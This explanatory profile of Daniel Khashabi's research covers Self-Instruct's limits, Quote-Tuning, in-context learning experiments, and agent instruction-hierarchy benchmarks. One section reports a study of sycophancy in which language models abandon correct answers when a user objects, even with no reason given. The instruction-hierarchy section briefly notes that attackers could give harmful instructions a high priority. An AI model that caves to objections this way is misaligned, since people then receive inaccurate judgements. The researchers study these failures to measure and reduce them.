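Other groups adopted the method quickly. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes Alpaca, an instruction-following model from Stanford, as a notable application. Alpaca's developers used Self-Instruct to generate the instructions but took the answers from text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model. This was an important change to the method because the model was no longer trained on its own output.

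The most direct objection to such data is that it can pass on the model's errors. One of the Self-Instruct authors checked one example from each of 200 generated tasks. The instruction made sense in 92% of cases, but the output was acceptable in 58%, and all parts were correct in 54%. In one faulty example, GPT-3 answered the question "What is your salary?" with computer code.

Wang and colleagues replied that even flawed examples often had the right format or were partly correct, and that training on them still helped. But the errors did limit the model. When the researchers had InstructGPT-003 rewrite all the outputs, the resulting model did 10 percentage points better in the human evaluation.

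*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Meta, reduced the reliance on generated answers. The group started with text that people had written for the web and had a model generate an instruction to match each passage. The model therefore did not have to generate the answer, though human-written text can still contain mistakes. The model then selected the best pairs for further training. On the Alpaca leaderboard, after two rounds, it outperformed every other model that was built on Meta's LLaMA and had not learned from another model's answers.

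Another worry is that the generated instructions may lack variety, since a model tends to repeat what was common in its training text. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their method might work poorly for unusual requests and might amplify social stereotypes. More than half of the generated instructions had a ROUGE-L overlap below 0.3 with every seed task, which is some evidence of variety. But ROUGE-L compares wording, and differently worded instructions can describe much the same task. In the human evaluation, the benefit of adding more instructions nearly levelled off after about 16,000, which suggests that many of the later ones added little.

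Researchers responded by changing what the model saw before it generated new tasks. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment* added a step in which the model generates topics before writing instructions about them. In a parallel project, *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2023) used tasks from *Super-NaturalInstructions* as seeds and an already instruction-tuned model as the generator. A model trained on their data outperformed Tk-Instruct on several benchmarks, and they presented generated data as a cheaper alternative to paying online workers. This is good evidence that generated tasks can compete with human-written ones, although both the seeds and the generator depended on earlier human work.

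The hardest objection to answer is that a model may learn the style of a good response without the ability behind it. GPT-3's score of 45.0 with worked examples is consistent with this, as are some of the graded responses. Asked to rewrite "David wears a hat everyday" with alliteration, the Self-Instruct model returned almost the same sentence. The improvement from InstructGPT-003's answers does not settle the question, because better answers could have improved style, content or both. The objection matters less for Self-Instruct's original aim of making a model follow instructions than it does when developers treat a fluent small model as equal to the larger one whose answers it learned from.

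Interest in the method has continued despite these objections. Paper Digest's March 2026 edition ranked Self-Instruct as the most influential paper from ACL 2023, though influence is weak evidence of the quality of generated data. Khashabi's later work on *RATIONALYST* relies on existing text, so it is closer to Meta's approach than to having a model generate everything itself.

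## What does his Johns Hopkins group study, and what has he said about AI in public?

At Johns Hopkins, Khashabi and his students study when people can rely on language models. They have worked on making answers easier to check, on how much a model learns from the examples in its input, and on why it changes its answer when a user objects. In their 2026 papers, they turn to agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as fixing software or using a website. In public, Khashabi has expressed excitement about language models but has warned about hype, false answers and surveillance.

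### His doctoral students

Khashabi advises at least three doctoral students, two of them jointly with Benjamin Van Durme. Tianjian Li, who began the PhD in 2024 after a master's degree at Johns Hopkins, names only Khashabi as an adviser. Jingyu (Jack) Zhang and Hannah Collison name both professors. Collison started in August 2025 after working as a software engineer at Microsoft, and is developing ways to use language models to measure the impact of research publications.

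Aayush Mishra, who worked with Khashabi on in-context learning, is a student of Anqi Liu, another Johns Hopkins computer scientist. Other co-authors may be Khashabi's students, but a joint paper doesn't show who advises whom.

Zhang led several of the group's main papers, holds an Amazon doctoral fellowship and is a student researcher at Meta. Amazon and the US Office of Naval Research funded the first of those papers described here.

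### Answers that people can check

Language models often produce false statements that sound right. They can cite sources, but the citations may be irrelevant or wrong, and readers still have to compare them with the answer. In *Verifiable by Design* (2024), Zhang, Marone and colleagues used a method they called Quote-Tuning to train a model to repeat exact wording from a trusted source, Wikipedia, so that a program can find the copied parts.

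The method rewards a response according to its QUIP score, the share of its text that appears word for word in Wikipedia:

QUIP = 25-character sequences in the response that appear in Wikipedia ÷ all 25-character sequences in the response

The sequences overlap, so a response of 100 characters contains 76 of them. If 38 appear in Wikipedia, the score is 50%. The researchers made the check fast by using a Bloom filter, a compact index for testing whether a piece of text is in a large collection.

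Training has three steps:

1. The model generates several responses to each question.
2. A program scores them and picks two of similar length, one with a clearly higher QUIP score. If several pairs qualify, it takes the pair with the highest average.
3. Fine-tuning makes the higher-scoring response more likely and the other less likely, relative to the original model.

Nobody has to rate the responses by hand. In one example, the researchers asked Meta's Llama 2 which basketball player had won the most NBA MVP awards. The original model named LeBron James, and its response scored 3.9%. After Quote-Tuning, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who won six, and its response scored 60.6%.

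The table shows average QUIP scores. For the last column, the original model produced 32 responses each time, and a program kept the one with the highest score.

| Test | Original model (%) | After Quote-Tuning (%) | Best of 32 responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search questions, as in training | 34.9 | 54.5 | 50.4 |
| Questions from a Reddit forum | 26.8 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| Continuing a Wikipedia passage | 25.7 | 59.2 | 47.9 |

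The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 130%, comes from the last test. Quoting is easier in that test because the model is given the opening words of a Wikipedia passage. On the two sets of questions, the increase was about 55%, which is a better guide to what a user would notice.

Quote-Tuning also raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 46.6% to 51.5% on a benchmark of common misconceptions. Scores on each of four tests of general ability fell by less than two points.

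Twenty-five characters is only four or five words, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones. A model could copy the phrase about a record six awards exactly and attach it to the wrong player. Quote-Tuning leaves readers less text to check, but they still have to check how the copied pieces fit together.

In a 2025 paper listed in the ACL Anthology, Zhang, Khashabi and others used Bloom filters to find long passages copied from copyrighted works. Their program, BloomScrub, rewrites such a passage and checks it again. If a long quotation remains, the program can refuse to answer.

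Khashabi and colleagues also worked on fixing a flaw in automatic fact-checking. A common method splits a response into small claims and measures how many are true, so a model can raise its score by repeating itself or adding obvious facts. Their tool, Core, counts only claims that are distinct and informative.

### What models learn from examples

Self-Instruct depended on in-context learning, but researchers still disagree about how in-context learning works. The examples in the input may simply help a model retrieve a task it already learned in training, or the model may learn something new from them.

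Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, tried to separate these two explanations by replacing some of the words in the examples and the test question with unrelated ones. In the reversible version, a word always had the same replacement, such as "apple" for every "school". In the irreversible version, a word got a new random replacement each time it appeared, so nobody could work out the original text.

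Both versions changed the same words, so a model should do better on the reversible one only if it learns from the consistent pattern. The researchers swapped words of similar frequency, because models tend to handle common words better. They also chose examples that contained the replaced words from the test question, so the model had a chance to learn the code.

The table shows how many percentage points more each model scored with the reversible code, after 20 examples.

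| Task | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | OLMo | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Is an Amazon review positive? | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| Which sentence ending fits? | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Whom or what does a pronoun mean? | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

Fang and colleagues describe the gap as small but consistent across four datasets and six models. The gap is clear for the reviews but less so for the other two tasks, where two of the eight differences are negative and one is zero. The remaining two models, a larger Llama 3.1 and an instruction-tuned one, showed gaps similar to the basic version's.

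On the Amazon reviews, Llama's advantage grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with 50, as expected if the model was learning the code from the examples. More examples made little difference on the sentence and pronoun tasks, but Llama was close to random guessing on both, so those tasks could hardly show much learning.

The review results are good evidence that models learn from their input, but they support the claim that models decode it less strongly. If "today" replaces every "love", a model can learn that "today" tends to appear in positive reviews without recovering "love". The researchers also looked for the original words in the models' internal layers and found only weak signs of them.

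*Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) finds that genomic models, which learn to predict the next unit of a DNA sequence, can pick up patterns from examples in their input, like language models. When Khashabi announced the result in November 2025, he wrote that researchers had treated this ability as "deeply tied to human language" ever since the GPT-2 paper.

A model trained only on DNA can't be retrieving a task it learned from English text, so the finding is strong evidence that in-context learning doesn't require words or grammar. But DNA has many repeated patterns of its own, and a genomic model may still be relying on ones it learned in training.

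### Why a model gives in to an objection

Developers often use language models as judges, for example to grade answers. Yet the same models tend to agree with a user who objects to their responses, which is known as sycophancy. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) investigated why models can compare conflicting arguments well but give in when one comes from a user.

They challenged a model's answer to a question with an opposing argument from another language model. They either sent the challenge as the user's next message or showed the model both arguments at once and asked it to judge between them. Some challenges contained full reasoning, some a shortened version and some only a different answer. Others imitated casual conversation, such as "Are you sure?"

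The experiments had three main results:

- Models were more likely to accept the opposing argument when it came as a follow-up from the user.
- Detailed reasoning made a challenge more persuasive, even when its conclusion was wrong.
- Casual feedback swayed models more than formal criticism did, even when the user gave no reason.

The first result suggests that models give in partly because of the conversation itself, not only because they can't tell which argument is better. The comparison doesn't show whether the cause is the order of the arguments, the user's authority or training that rewards agreement. Presenting two answers together is a safer way to have a model choose between them than arguing with its first choice.

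Two other 2025 papers in the ACL Anthology show that how well language models judge text depends on the task. Isabel Cachola, Khashabi and Mark Dredze tested eight standard readability formulas and found that most matched people's judgements poorly. Language models did better, with a correlation of up to 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match. In CLAIMCHECK, Khashabi and others tested models on criticisms from reviews of machine-learning papers. The models could classify the criticisms, but they were worse than experts at identifying which claim each one disputed.

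### Agents and conflicting instructions

An AI agent may receive conflicting instructions from its developer, its user, files, software tools and other agents. Developers usually train models to rank instructions by a few fixed roles, so that a developer's rule overrides a user's request.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* that a few roles aren't enough to rank instructions. In a group chat, for example, an administrator and an ordinary member both count as users, although the administrator may have more authority. The researchers instead attached a priority to each instruction and told the model which one takes precedence when two conflict.

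Suppose a coding agent receives these three instructions, where 1 is the highest priority:

| Priority | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 1 | Indent with four spaces |
| 2 | Put text in single quotation marks |
| 3 | Indent with tabs |

The first and third instructions conflict, so the agent should use four spaces. It should also use single quotation marks, because nothing conflicts with the second.

The benchmark has 853 tasks, with up to 12 priority levels. About half are coding problems, and the other half draws on 46 real agents. A model passes a task only if it follows every winning instruction and, for coding, its program works. The best of 13 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%.

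The researchers contrast these scores with the more than 99% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. But their test is much stricter, because a single mistake fails the whole task. The coding tasks average six winning style rules. A model that followed each rule 92% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all six only about 61% of the time, which is close to GPT-5.4's best coding score of 60.9%.

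A separate experiment is better evidence that the priorities themselves cause errors. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning rules the same but increased the levels from six to 12 and added conflicts. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 points, depending on the model.

They also changed the priority numbers slightly without changing their order. The correct result stayed the same, but for five of six models, at least 8% of the tasks switched between pass and fail. Some of those switches could be ordinary variation between runs.

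In the benchmark, the researchers assume that someone trustworthy has set the priorities. They warn that an attacker could try to give a harmful instruction a high priority, and they leave that problem to later work.

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun et al., 2026), which Khashabi co-wrote with many others, presents a common set of labels for describing what AI agents do with their instructions. The labels are based on 565 descriptions of agents in research papers. They cover 10 broad actions, such as planning and reasoning, which divide into 46 narrower actions and then 120 specific ones. A language model can apply the labels to the long record of an agent's work.

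The team applied the labels to 100 records from each of three agents. Two of the agents, HyperAgent and SWE-Agent, fix software, but their mix of actions differed. Reasoning made up 24.0% of HyperAgent's labelled actions and 15.7% of SWE-Agent's. Carrying out a step, such as running a command, made up 17.3% for HyperAgent and 29.5% for SWE-Agent.

These figures describe what the agents recorded, so they partly depend on how developers designed each system. To check the labels, two authors independently labelled only 20 new sentences. They agreed well on the broad actions, but somewhat less on the narrower ones.

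In the long term, Zhang aims to build safe agents that can work together on long tasks. Judging by that aim and these two papers, the group appears to be shifting its focus from the reliability of single answers to the reliability of agents.

### The 2023 interview and other comments

The Hub, Johns Hopkins's news site, interviewed Khashabi in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The interview's opening appears in a beSpacific blog post with the same title, *Where is ChatGPT taking us?* Khashabi said ChatGPT might seem like a sudden revolution but had developed gradually over many years. He also saw it as a chance "to revise our understanding of what it means to be intelligent".

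In the interview, he warned about hype and falsehoods in fluent prose, and he worried about surveillance. He preferred the goal of "intelligence augmentation", in which computers extend people's abilities. Quote-Tuning, which his group released the following year, fits two of these views because it addresses fluent falsehoods and helps people check an answer instead of having to trust the model.

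He was just as wary of claims that language models would put researchers out of work. In March 2023 Khashabi wrote that he had overheard someone call GPT-4 the end of natural language processing and computer vision. He thought this was as absurd as saying the first iPhone had ended phone technology. The next month he called the models covered in his course "a must-know" for computer science undergraduates looking for jobs.

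In October 2022, Khashabi objected that more and more papers based their main findings on new GPT-3 models whose training OpenAI had barely described. He asked, "How can we do scientific research on these murky foundations?"

His group's later choices partly reflect this concern. Both Quote-Tuning and the code experiment used models that anyone can download and examine. But downloading a model doesn't reveal its training data. Zhang and colleagues had to assume that Llama 2 was trained on Wikipedia, because Meta had not published the data.

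### How his forecasts turned out

In the interview, Khashabi also predicted assistants that could do things on the web and models that could process images as well as text. Both now exist, though the web assistants took longer to become useful.

His group tested an early version of the first idea about a year later. *TurkingBench* (Xu, Kordi and colleagues, 2024) collects real web pages that researchers had made for paid online workers. Each page has written instructions and places for answers, and many contain images. A model must complete the page by typing in a box or selecting a button, and a program compares its answers with those the workers gave.

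The benchmark has 158 tasks and about 32,200 examples. GPT-4 and the other models did better than chance but still had a lot of room for improvement. Some of the models could process images, so the second forecast had already come true.

By May 2026, Gao and colleagues had described agents that navigate websites and sometimes run for hours or days. They wrote that agents often fail and recover several times during these long runs before finishing. This description confirms the broad forecast about web assistants, but it doesn't provide a new TurkingBench score or show how reliable the agents are.

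A search found no later public statement by Khashabi on AI risk or regulation.
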